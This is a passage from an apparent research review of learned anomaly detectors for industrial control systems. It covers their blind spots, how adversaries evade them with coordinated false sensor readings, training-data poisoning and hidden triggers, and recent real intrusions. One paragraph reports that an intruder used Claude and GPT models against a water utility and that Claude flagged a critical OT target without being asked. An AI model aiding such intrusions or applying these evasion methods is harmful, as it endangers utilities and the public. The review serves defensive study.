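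The detectors learned much less about how readings change over time. The plain autoencoder could not learn this because it receives readings from only one moment at a time. Shuffling the order of normal data leaves each moment's readings unchanged, so they still look normal to it. The recurrent and convolutional autoencoders both receive consecutive readings, but only the recurrent one made much use of their order. Training a network on consecutive readings does not guarantee that it will use their order, especially if it can reconstruct normal data well without it.

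PASAD missed frozen readings in the earlier experiment, where they froze at the sensor's average, which is the centre of PASAD's normal cluster. It passed the later test, where they froze at the sensor's last reported value, which could be far from that centre. Erba notes that recall falls when the frozen value is close to the average. PASAD therefore responds more to the value at which a reading freezes than to whether it has stopped changing, so its pass on the later test is not evidence that it recognises frozen sensors in general.

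Erba also built a detector that catches all three kinds of signal without equations from an engineer. One part fits a linear model that predicts the seven tank levels from the other continuous sensors. The other raises an alarm when a sensor varies less than it ever did in training. Together, the two parts had a recall of 1.00 on both frozen and shuffled readings, with a precision of about 0.9. On the original attacks, their recall was 0.61, slightly below that of the autoencoders.

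This is good evidence that a recording of normal operation contains enough information to check all three properties. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Erba designed the two parts with these tests in mind. The linear model detected every shuffled sample but only 18% of the original attack samples, so a detector can pass a test of plausible change and still miss most attacks.

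### When the benchmark hides its own attacks

Erba and Tippenhauer used a version of BATADAL in which the attacks are not concealed. In the original, the organisers hid the effects of most attacks behind replayed or shifted readings. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used the original to test six detectors trained on a year of normal data: PCA, three autoencoders, a neural forecaster and an isolation forest, which scores a reading by how easily random splits separate it from the rest.

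Two of the seven test attacks switched on a reserve pump without hiding it, and nearly every detector kept the alarm on throughout. Four others were concealed. The detectors flagged the start of most attacks but stopped flagging them once the concealment took effect, and none kept the alarm on for more than 36% of any concealed attack. By comparison, a detector that checks physical relations kept the alarm on for 82% to 99% of each.

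Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute this to daily demand and pump switching, which cause the largest swings in a water network. A model trained to reproduce normal data mainly learns those swings. Suppose two neighbouring pressures each vary over the day with a standard deviation of 5 metres of water, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres. Shifting one reading by 1 metre moves it by a fifth of its own standard deviation but moves the difference by ten times its standard deviation. A detector that averages errors over all channels may barely respond, even though the two readings are clearly inconsistent.

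One of the concealed attacks was of this kind. The replayed readings from one pumping station no longer matched the live readings from the station next to it. PCA kept the alarm on for 17% of that attack, the plain autoencoder for 14% and the other four not at all.

This result is less favourable to autoencoders than Erba's, in which they caught partial repeats. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Erba often repeated a large share of the channels, which creates many contradictions at once, and left the effects of the attack visible in the rest, whereas the organisers of BATADAL concealed those effects. Their data also contain one record an hour, while Erba's version has one every 15 minutes. Together, the two results suggest that autoencoders learn the strongest relations between sensors and respond to large violations of them but miss smaller ones.

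### Foundation models for time series

Google trained TimesFM, a forecasting model, on billions of data points from many fields. An operator can use it without training it on the plant's data, in which case it has not learned how that plant works. It also forecasts each sensor's readings separately, so it does not model how sensors depend on each other.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) applied TimesFM to SWaT. In the plotted stretch, the forecasting error jumped when the anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. TimesFM bases each forecast on the last 100 readings. Once all 100 come from the attack, it forecasts how the attack will continue, much as the autoregressive model adapts to a frozen sensor.

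Uray and colleagues report an F1 score close to zero for this method, even with the threshold that worked best on the test data. That score is hard to explain, because flagging every sample would score about 0.22. A second method, which applied an isolation forest to TimesFM's internal representations, scored 0.480, compared with 0.833 for PCA and 0.782 for the overall size of the readings. PCA has an advantage because it keeps one fixed description of normal operation, so an attack that lasts for hours remains abnormal. This advantage is especially large on SWaT, which includes a 598-minute attack. Uray and colleagues suggest using models like TimesFM to detect when conditions change.

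A foundation model did better in the test most similar to Erba and Tippenhauer's. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) tested TimesFM on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points. Their attacks used replayed normal readings and false readings calculated to pass a conventional detector based on the grid's equations. They report that TimesFM detected attacks as well as or better than the conventional detector.

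The false readings were designed to pass the conventional detector, and the simulated adversary did not know about TimesFM. The test therefore shows that a second, different detector can catch what the first one misses, but not that TimesFM learned how the grid works. A repeat may also have been detectable from the jump at its start, which would fit the errors that Uray and colleagues found at the edges of an anomaly. However, Anand and colleagues measure how the forecasting errors vary on clean data before they set the alarm, which could restore some information about relations between sensors.

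### Graph and transformer detectors

Graph networks explicitly link sensors to each other, and transformers learn how much weight to give each input when processing another. Both designs should be well suited to checking whether sensors agree. However, no one appears to have run tests like Erba and Tippenhauer's on a graph or transformer detector from 2025 or 2026.

PhaseNet++, the detector by Bommireddy and colleagues, combines both designs and comes with a specific argument about replayed readings. When a pump starts, the sensors downstream respond after characteristic delays. If someone replays one sensor's old readings, its values look normal but its timing no longer matches the others. PhaseNet++ converts each window of readings into frequencies and keeps the phase, which records the timing of each frequency within the window. It then links two sensors $a$ and $b$ according to

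$$A_{ab} = \left|\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=0}^{F-1} e^{\mathrm{i}(\Phi_a(f)-\Phi_b(f))}\right|$$

where $\Phi_a(f)$ is the phase of sensor $a$ at frequency $f$ and $F$ is 65. The result is 1 if the phase difference is the same at every frequency.

The argument about replay remains untested, because the test data contained only normal operation and SWaT's recorded attacks. The formula also fits that argument poorly, because a fixed delay shifts the phase more at high frequencies than at low ones, so the phase differences vary with frequency. For an ideal signal and a copy delayed by two seconds, the differences cancel almost completely and the formula gives $1/65$, or about 0.02. The formula therefore links sensors that move at the same instant more strongly than those that follow each other at a steady delay. PhaseNet++ also reconstructs each sensor's phase directly and might learn delays that way,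 but only a test with replayed readings could establish this.

A detector that learns a graph from data may not have learned the plant's structure either. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that presents its learned weights as clues to the cause of an alarm. They also report a warning from PCGAT's developers, who built another graph detector, that weights learned purely from data may not match the physical or causal relations in the plant. Such a mismatch is hard to notice on normal data when channels always move together, as those for a pump and its valve might.

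Detectors have done well against false readings mostly in simulations, and those results may not carry over to a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors against disturbances designed to match a threat model, using a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. On the simulator, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural detectors had detection rates of at least 0.89 on only two. Detection rates changed unevenly on the real facility, where the neural detectors had the lowest rates.

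## How could an adversary exploit what a detector overlooks?

Erba and Tippenhauer gave their four detectors crude false readings, such as frozen values and noise. A real adversary could tailor false readings to the detector. How much that would help depends on what the adversary wants, knows and can alter, which together make up the threat model. Evasion means manipulating a deployed detector's inputs so that an attack raises no alarm. Unlike corrupting the training data, it leaves the detector itself unchanged.

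### Access, knowledge and purpose

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, place the adversary between the PLCs and the SCADA system, so pumps and valves keep responding to the true readings. The threat model has three degrees of access:

| Compromised equipment | Readings the adversary can see | Readings the adversary can alter |
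|---|---|---|
| the SCADA system | all | all |
| a network tap and one substation | all | those from the substation |
| one substation | those from the substation | those from the substation |

Pumping stations in a water network can be kilometres from the reservoir, so an adversary who controls a single site is more plausible than one who controls every site. But an adversary who takes over the historian or the computer that runs the detector could alter the detector's inputs without tampering with the rest of the plant.

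Adversaries differ in their knowledge of the detector as well as their access. This knowledge can range from the detector's model, current state and exact threshold to only the fact that the plant uses some form of deep learning. In other fields, attackers can often submit trial inputs and learn from the results. Erba and colleagues exclude this for plants because each trial could raise an alarm.

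The adversary's purpose determines what the false readings have to achieve. Someone who wants to hide damage has to make an abnormal process look normal, for example by reporting a level of 1 metre when a tank is about to overflow. Someone who wants to mislead the operators can start with a healthy plant. If a half-full tank appears nearly empty, an operator may open the inlet and make it overflow. The adversary can do this without commanding a valve, but has to predict how the operator will react.

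### Why a shortcut makes deception cheaper

An adversary has to satisfy only what the detector checks. If the detector checks only whether the tank level is within its usual range, the adversary can evade it by reporting a single plausible value. Choosing that value requires almost no knowledge of the plant.

A mass-balance check makes it harder to hide a rise in the water level, because the reported level has to agree with the reported flows. The adversary must also falsify a flow meter and, if another rule ties that flow to a valve's position, the valve's reported state. These devices may report through different PLCs or stand at different sites, and the false values have to stay consistent for as long as the attack lasts. An adversary can avoid this work when the detector relies on a shortcut, even if that detector has the same benchmark score as one that checks mass balance.

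Erba and colleagues tested attacks that replayed sensor readings from the same time on an earlier, normal day. Because a partial replay contradicts the live channels, it generally hid an attack from the autoencoder only if the adversary controlled at least 95% of the channels, or 41 of the 43 in BATADAL. Optimised manipulation of sensor readings has also hidden real anomalies from reconstruction detectors, both in recorded data and on a working testbed. The relations an autoencoder learns between sensors therefore make crude replay harder, but they do not rule out more careful deception.

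### Two meters on one pipe

A detector can have a blind spot even if every rule it uses is correct. Suppose two meters measure the pressure in the same pipe. The detector checks only their difference $d$, and the operator acts on their average $a$:

$$d = m_1 - m_2, \qquad a = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}$$

Both meters read 4 bar, the true pressure. The table shows what happens when someone alters the readings. Its last column gives the largest gap between either meter and a third meter that still reads 4 bar.

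| Change to the readings | Difference | Average | Gap to a third meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 bar to the first | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| add 1 bar to both | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| add 1 bar to the first, subtract 1 from the second | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The equal shift moves the average by one bar and leaves the difference at zero. An operator who believes the pressure is 5 bar might slow the pumps and leave customers with too little pressure. The opposite shift in the last row doubles the difference but doesn't change the average.

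Whether a detector's blind spot matters depends on how people use the readings. Any change to the two readings is a combination of an equal shift and an opposite shift. The detector responds only to the opposite shift and the average only to the equal shift, so the detector gives the operator no protection against an adversary who shifts both readings equally. The same blind spot would be harmless if the operator used the meters only to decide when one of them needed recalibration, because that decision depends on the difference between them.

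Testing with random faults would not reveal the problem. A fault in one meter always changes the difference, so the detector would catch every single-meter fault larger than the noise.

An independent third meter can reveal when an adversary shifts the first two together, because their readings will differ from the third. Its data path must also be independent, since an adversary who controls a PLC shared by all three meters can shift all three readings. The check also needs some tolerance for noise, so a shift smaller than the tolerance would still pass.

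### The same gap in power grids

Power engineers have known about this kind of gap since 2009. A grid's control centre collects more measurements than it needs and computes the grid state that best fits them. It then compares the measurements with the values that this state implies. A large total mismatch suggests a faulty meter.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the extended version of their 2009 paper, that this test cannot detect false measurements that together describe another possible state of the grid. The estimate moves to the false state, and the mismatch between the estimate and the measurements stays the same. Similarly, if an attacker makes two pressure meters on the same pipe both read 5 bar, comparing them won't reveal the attack, because a pipe at 5 bar would produce the same readings.

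The researchers simulated standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. In most cases, an adversary who compromised ten meters could introduce a chosen error into one part of the largest grid's estimated state. Control centres normally tolerate small mismatches, which gave the adversary some extra freedom to falsify readings.

The test uses the grid's physical equations, or a linear approximation of them, to find meters that disagree with the rest. This is what its designers intended, so no shortcut is involved. They assumed that bad measurements would produce large mismatches, which is reasonable for independent faults but not for coordinated false values.

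The attack requires the adversary to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally known only to the control centre. The adversary must also tamper with meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or alter the readings on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues add that the linear approximation is less accurate for large grids, and that experienced operators may notice something odd in the estimate.

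### Auditing a learned detector for blind spots

With a learned detector, engineers have no short list of equations to inspect for such gaps. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, a study from October, propose a number that tells a defender which data sources to verify first. Their visibility margin is the least evidence a manipulation must leave in the detector's residual per unit of harm to some other model that uses the same data:

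$$\text{margin} = \min \frac{\text{size of the change in the residual}}{\text{harmful change in the other model's output}}$$

The minimum covers all small changes that the compromised sources allow. If both pressure meters are compromised, the margin is 0, because an equal shift moves the average and leaves no evidence. If the detector also compares each of them with a trustworthy third meter, an equal shift of 1 bar produces two differences of 1 bar, and the margin rises to

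$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$$

Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check never lowers the margin. A second dataset in the study, on crop yields, illustrates this. Its five sources form 31 possible combinations, and the detector had a harmful blind spot for six of them. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the number of blind spots to two, and adding a check on acreage removed those two.

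#### The hydraulic test rig

The main data come from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels and 2,205 recorded work cycles. The researchers summarised each channel in each cycle with five numbers, such as its mean and maximum, which gave 85 inputs. Four models used these inputs to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, a vessel that stores pressurised fluid. The detector used principal component analysis but kept the directions in which normal data vary least. Normal cycles barely move along those directions, so movement there is suspicious.

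With eight such directions, the detector performed well by ordinary standards, flagging 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions with a false-positive rate of 3.18%. The researchers then audited combinations of one to four channels, each paired with one of the four predictions. In 64.7% of these cases, the detector was blind to first order, meaning a small change could move the prediction while the residual stayed constant, apart from effects that shrink faster than the change itself.

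With four directions or fewer, at least 98.9% of the cases were blind, largely because the compromised channels could change in more ways than the detector had numbers to check. No cases were blind with all 85 directions, but the residual then includes all the ordinary variation between cycles, so a small inconsistency may not raise it above the threshold.

Vulnerability to manipulation depends as much on what is being predicted as on the detector. With the same detector and the same pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin for the cooler prediction was about 450 times as large as the margin for the accumulator prediction. A simulated manipulation of this pair moved the accumulator prediction far more than the cooler prediction.

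#### From blind spots to real failures

A first-order blind spot does not guarantee a successful attack, because the calculation describes small changes around an average cycle, and these may not be enough to alter a decision. Chebolu and colleagues ran simulated attacks on the complete system to test this. They counted a failure only if a correct prediction became falsely reassuring, such as a degraded cooler appearing healthy, and no alarm followed. In 680 audit cases set aside for this test, they found 94 failures, or 14%. This is much lower than 64.7%, though the two figures come from different sets of cases.

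The researchers then compared several orders in which a defender with limited time could check the cases. The table gives the median number of failures found across five splits of the data.

| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Most sensitive prediction first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
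| Lowest visibility margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The margin clearly beat random order and the ranking by closeness to the threshold. But a simple baseline did equally well, using only how strongly a prediction responds to the compromised channels and ignoring the detector. On this rig, a defender who only needed a list of priorities could use the baseline. Unlike the baseline, the margin also identifies the changes to which the detector barely responds, which suggests where another check would help.

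Chebolu and colleagues also audited GDN, a graph network, and TranAD, a transformer. Neither had an exact blind spot in the cases they examined, but some changes were hundreds of thousands of times less visible than others. Manipulations aimed at a particular prediction exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations of channels and predictions in each data split. The more capable designs therefore still had blind spots, though weak rather than exact ones.

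Keeping the detector secret offered only partial protection. The simulated adversary moved predictions by a median of 0.155 on a standardised scale when it had full knowledge of the models. When it used substitute models of the same design, some trained on as little as a tenth of the data, the median shift was between 0.058 and 0.156.

These results come from a laboratory rig used to predict wear, not to keep a plant running. The simulated adversary did not have to respect the physics of the process over time, which would rule out some manipulations in a working plant. The margin is useful only for ranking cases within one audit. Across all operating states and attacks, it had almost no correlation with the harm that followed (−0.075).

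### What intruders did in 2025 and 2026

An adversary who can coordinate false readings from several devices often has enough access to cause harm more directly, by changing a setting, stopping a pump or locking out the operators. Most of the documented intrusions of 2025 and 2026 used these more direct methods.

In late July 2026, intruders accessed internet-exposed controllers at water utilities. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, which cut operators off from their equipment. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, including at organisations with mature cybersecurity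 programmes.

CISA counted more than 100 targeted water systems in a single month but found no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026) reports that the attacks affected at least 12 states and that the US government tentatively attributed them to Iran.

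None of this required imitating normal readings. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the July intruders did not even exploit conventional software vulnerabilities. A process detector that depended on the affected controllers would have lost its data, as the operators did, and the missing data would itself have been a warning.

Another campaign, under way since at least March 2026, came closer to deception. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes intruders who manipulated the data on operators' displays. Their changes to control programs also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered program still performed its ordinary functions but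 overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

To hide what was happening, these intruders removed the alarms instead of trying to avoid triggering them. A separate detector with its own data source might have detected the unsafe state, but one that received the same false data as the displays might not have. An earlier example is the Stuxnet malware, which, as Erba and colleagues note, slowed nuclear centrifuges while reporting false sensor readings.

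CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 that were intended to cause destruction. The targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat-and-power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The attacks did not disrupt energy generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). A follow-up by CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another attack in December 2025, involving a private mobile network, on a second heat-and-power plant.

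The attacks on refrigeration systems in October and November 2026 were even cruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that intruders set supermarket systems in Europe to temperatures as high as 50 °C, and that cold rooms at France's national blood service reached 110 °C. A simple range check would catch either temperature, provided the true reading reached someone who could act on it. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that US agencies warned attackers could also prevent operators from seeing current temperatures.

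An adversary can also do harm without falsifying any values. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* describes a laboratory study from the University of British Columbia in which researchers blocked selected encrypted messages between a model water plant and its cloud-based SCADA system. One pump started about 15 minutes late, and a simulated valve stayed open more than nine minutes too long. The researchers needed control of a router on the path but never read the messages. Erba and colleagues expect authenticated sensor readings to eventually stop falsification, but they would not prevent this attack, because authentication does not ensure that messages are delivered.

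### Is anyone likely to deceive a learned detector?

The main reason to take the threat seriously is the information intruders are now collecting. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count of only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, but it also reports a finding by Dragos, an industrial security company, that several groups have begun to map control loops and copy configuration files and alarm data. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that one group spent months doing this across US infrastructure. Lee heads Dragos, which has a commercial interest in plants buying more monitoring, but the FBI advisory independently describes intruders who copied control programs from PLCs. Someone with these files would know much more about how a plant's readings relate to one another, and an attacker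 needs that knowledge to produce consistent false readings.

AI tools may also make that study quicker. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's OT as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one. But Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques, and the intruder failed to reach the OT.

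None of these accounts mentions an intruder who deceived a learned detector. This absence is weak evidence that it has never happened, because successful evasion triggers no alarm, and Lee reports that too many organisations lack the monitoring to work out what happened in an incident. A simpler explanation is that intruders have had little reason to try. Public evidence of learned detectors in working plants is scarce, and a missing password is easier to exploit than a detector's blind spot. For a utility whose controllers are still exposed to the internet, disconnecting them is more urgent than auditing a detector. Subtle evasion matters more at well-defended sites, where an intruder has to remain unnoticed long enough to cause damage.

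## How could corrupted training data weaken a detector?

An adversary who can corrupt the training data can create a blind spot instead of searching for one. A normal-only detector accepts whatever resembles its training data, so if those data include an attack labeled as normal, it will accept similar attacks. In the tank example, the detector that compared the reported rise in level with the rise implied by the flow meters gave a frozen reading a score of 0.21, its distance to the nearest normal point. If the training data had included one unnoticed minute in which the sensor froze in the same way, the nearest point would have been an exact match and the score would have been 0.

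*IMPACT* (2026), which proposes a time-series detector, explains that models trained on contaminated data classify later anomalies as normal if those anomalies resemble the contaminating samples. Such a detector may still catch other attacks, so its operators may not notice the problem.

### Accidents, poisoning and manipulation by the trainer

A training set is contaminated when it contains attack or corrupted data that its users assume is normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers assemble training data from historian exports, alarm logs and operators' notes. An attack can accidentally enter the normal archive if nobody labelled it, if the labels start or stop at the wrong time, or if someone merges the wrong files. Timing errors are easy to make because readings can stay disturbed long after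 an attack ends.

Public benchmarks also contain anomalies in their training data. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports them in 122 of the 259 recordings in a collection from Yahoo. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) found that including anomalies in the training data worsened detection on both credit-card transactions and GECCO, a water-quality dataset. Replacing squared error as the training objective helped, probably because squaring gives the most extreme samples the most influence.

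Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to weaken a detector trained on it. An intruder with access to the historian could alter stored readings or insert attack data among the normal records. An intruder who controls only a few sensors could send false readings while the plant records its next training set. The archive would then match what the sensors reported, so comparing it with a backup would not reveal the tampering.

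Whoever trains the model has even more control. A plant may buy its detector from a vendor that prepares the data and delivers a finished model. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) showed that an insider or outside trainer could insert a hidden trigger, an input pattern that makes the detector accept whatever accompanies it. The trigger cut average recall on BATADAL's attacks from 0.58 to 0.19. Without the trigger, accuracy on ordinary test data fell by less than two percentage points, so a buyer who checked only accuracy might have accepted the model. Recall on the same data fell from 0.60 to 0.47, but a buyer would need a clean model for comparison to notice. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2026 study of such triggers in industrial detectors.

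### Eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a comparison of 11 normal-only detectors on SWaT, using 449,919 samples of 44 channels. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

- random injection, which adds randomly chosen attack samples
- similarity-targeted injection, which adds the attack samples closest to the average normal sample
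- feature noise, which adds no attack samples but slightly distorts some of the normal ones

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The comparison took 429 runs, with three random seeds for each combination plus the uncontaminated baselines.

For every run, the researchers chose a new threshold to maximise F1 on clean validation data with attack labels, then tested the detector on clean data. If contamination had only raised or lowered all the scores, the new threshold would have compensated. A large drop in performance therefore means that the detector had begun to give attacks and normal samples similar scores.

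The table gives each detector's results with clean training data, followed by its largest drop in F1 under any type and amount of contamination.

| Detector | What the score measures | Clean F1 | Missed attack samples, clean | Largest F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | error in rebuilding 30 successive samples | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
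| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | variation in the angles to ten neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | error in rebuilding one sample | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | error in rebuilding a sample from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
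| Histogram scores (HBOS) | how rare each channel's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | distance to clusters of training samples | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | how easily random splits isolate the sample | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | distance from a centre computed without the most extreme samples | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

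Random injection did the most harm overall. At 1%, it lowered F1 to 0.398 for LOF, 0.335 for KNN, 0.305 for ABOD and 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The plain autoencoder's F1 fell gradually, to about 0.566 at 10%. Feature noise made little difference to any detector.

In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a program that always raised an alarm. All three also missed more than about 70% of attack samples in at least one condition. PCA initially ranked in the middle, but its lowest score, 0.768, was far above those of the five detectors that initially outscored the support vector machine.

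### Why detectors that rely on neighbours suffered most

KNN scores a sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest training sample, so five similar attack samples in the training data are enough to make a matching attack look normal. To save computing time, KNN, LOF and ABOD were trained on 50,000 samples. At the 1% contamination level, about 500 of these were attack samples. If they were injected at random, about 330 would have come from a single 598-minute attack in SWaT.

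LOF compares the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours. A lone attack sample lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours, but once hundreds of similar samples surround it, the densities match. ABOD instead checks whether a sample's neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction, as they do when the sample is far outside a cluster, or all around it, as they do when it is inside. Attack samples in the training data surround later samples from the same attack, which then seem to be inside a normal cluster.

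The stable detectors depend more on the training set as a whole. An isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 random samples. At 1% contamination, only two or three of the 256 would be attack samples, and at 10%, about 23. HBOS divides each channel's values into ten ranges and counts the training samples in each. If a previously empty range now holds 1% of the samples, values in that range are still rare. The support vector machine's boundary may leave up to 1% of the training samples outside, which could exclude most of the attack samples at the lowest contamination level. This cannot fully explain its stability, because its F1 fell by at most 0.068 even at 10% contamination.

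PCA is stable as long as the injected samples do not change which directions it keeps. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training samples comes from an attack that lies at distance $\delta$ from the centre, in a direction in which normal data barely vary. The variance in that direction rises by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$$

If $\delta$ is 3 and the directions PCA keeps have a variance of 1, contamination of 1% adds only 0.09 to the variance along the attack's direction. PCA would still ignore that direction and give the attack a high score. At 10% contamination, the injected samples make up 1/11 of the data and add 0.74. That is much closer to the variance of the directions PCA keeps, so PCA's stability under contamination is limited.

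Similarity-targeted injection, which adds the attack samples closest to normal data, often did less damage at low levels. These samples probably come from only a few attacks, so the detectors could still recognise the others. At 10%, the injected samples make up about 72% of the attack samples available, which must cover many more attacks. At that level, LOF, KNN and ABOD failed as well.

Similarity among the contaminating samples seems to matter as much as their number. *COMET* (2026) injected artificial anomalies into 5% to 25% of the training data for a detector that averages distances to several neighbours, and the detector's performance held up on four of five datasets. Those anomalies were scattered and of four different kinds, so a test anomaly would rarely have had several close matches among them.

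The isolation forest and HBOS were stable, but they missed 42% and 34% of attack samples, respectively, even with clean training data. HBOS examines each channel separately, so it cannot detect when readings from two sensors conflict.

### How far the SWaT results carry over

SWaT is a single plant, and one attack dominates the data. Ten of the 11 detectors also used random splits, which leave near-copies of test samples in the training set. These near-copies probably inflate the scores of detectors that rely on neighbours when the training data is clean. With contaminated data, the split probably exaggerates the harm, because the injected samples come from the same attacks as the test samples. In a real plant, an attack mistakenly included in the training data would be an earlier one, and a new attack might look quite different. The test is more realistic for an adversary who repeats an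 attack that went unnoticed the first time.

The LSTM autoencoder is hard to compare with the others. Its data was kept in time order, and it was tested on the second half of the attack period, where a window counted as an attack if any part of it was one. The attack samples used to contaminate its training data were drawn at random from all attack samples, so some may come from the same seconds as its test data, which could exaggerate its fall to 0.440.

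Ozbek and colleagues also tuned the detectors unequally. They tried 426 configurations of the plain autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, but left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings. They chose the final autoencoders partly by their F1 scores under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which may have made both look more resistant to it.

The most generous assumption is probably that the threshold is set on clean data. Few plants have labelled attacks for calibration, so engineers would usually set the threshold from the archive of normal operation, which may have the same contamination as the training data. Suppose that attack samples make up 1% of the archive and score higher than all the normal ones. A threshold at the 99.5th percentile would then fall in the middle of the attack scores. The detector would miss about half of all similar attack samples even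 if the contamination had not changed the model, so PCA's stability would not help.

The benchmark also did not include an adversary who designs the contamination for a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort anomaly detectors, especially those based on PCA. The feature noise was also very mild. Its standard deviation was 15% of each channel's own, so adding it to a tenth of the samples raises a channel's variance by only about 0.2%. Sensor errors that persist or affect several channels together could do more harm.

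An adversary may also corrupt training data to hide only a few attacks. Nijsse and colleagues divided SWaT's normal recording among ten simulated plants that trained a shared autoencoder. The plants kept their data private and sent only model updates to a coordinator, an arrangement called federated learning. Three plants trained on corrupted data. When the coordinator simply averaged the updates, recall on the attacks the adversary wanted to hide fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, and by 11.7 points in a separate experiment with 20 repetitions. Overall F1 did not fall, because those attacks filled too little of the test recording. Measuring recall separately for each attack would have revealed the loss, but only if the coordinator had examples of those attacks. Nijsse and colleagues propose checking each plant's data against process invariants before accepting its update.

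### Detectors that retrain themselves

A detector with an outdated model of normal operation raises false alarms. Nijsse and colleagues excluded SWaT's chemical sensors from training because their baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. Regular retraining can keep a detector up to date, but it also gives an adversary repeated chances to influence the model. A series of changes, each too small to raise an alarm, can shift what the detector accepts as normal.

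*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), the first study of poisoning against industrial autoencoders, concluded that they were more robust to it than detectors in other fields. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) then showed that poisoning could succeed, although tighter thresholds and longer input windows made it harder. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) found that poisoning was much harder, but still possible, in a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to the false readings.

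One safeguard is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. This keeps detected attacks out of the training set but lets missed ones in. The LSTM autoencoder in the SWaT benchmark missed 20% of attack windows even after training on clean data, and under this rule those windows would all count as normal in the next round. The rule also excludes genuine changes in the plant if they raise alarms, although those are the changes the detector most needs to learn.

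Some detectors store past examples and reuse them at every update to avoid forgetting earlier conditions. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corrupted example in that store can affect every later update.

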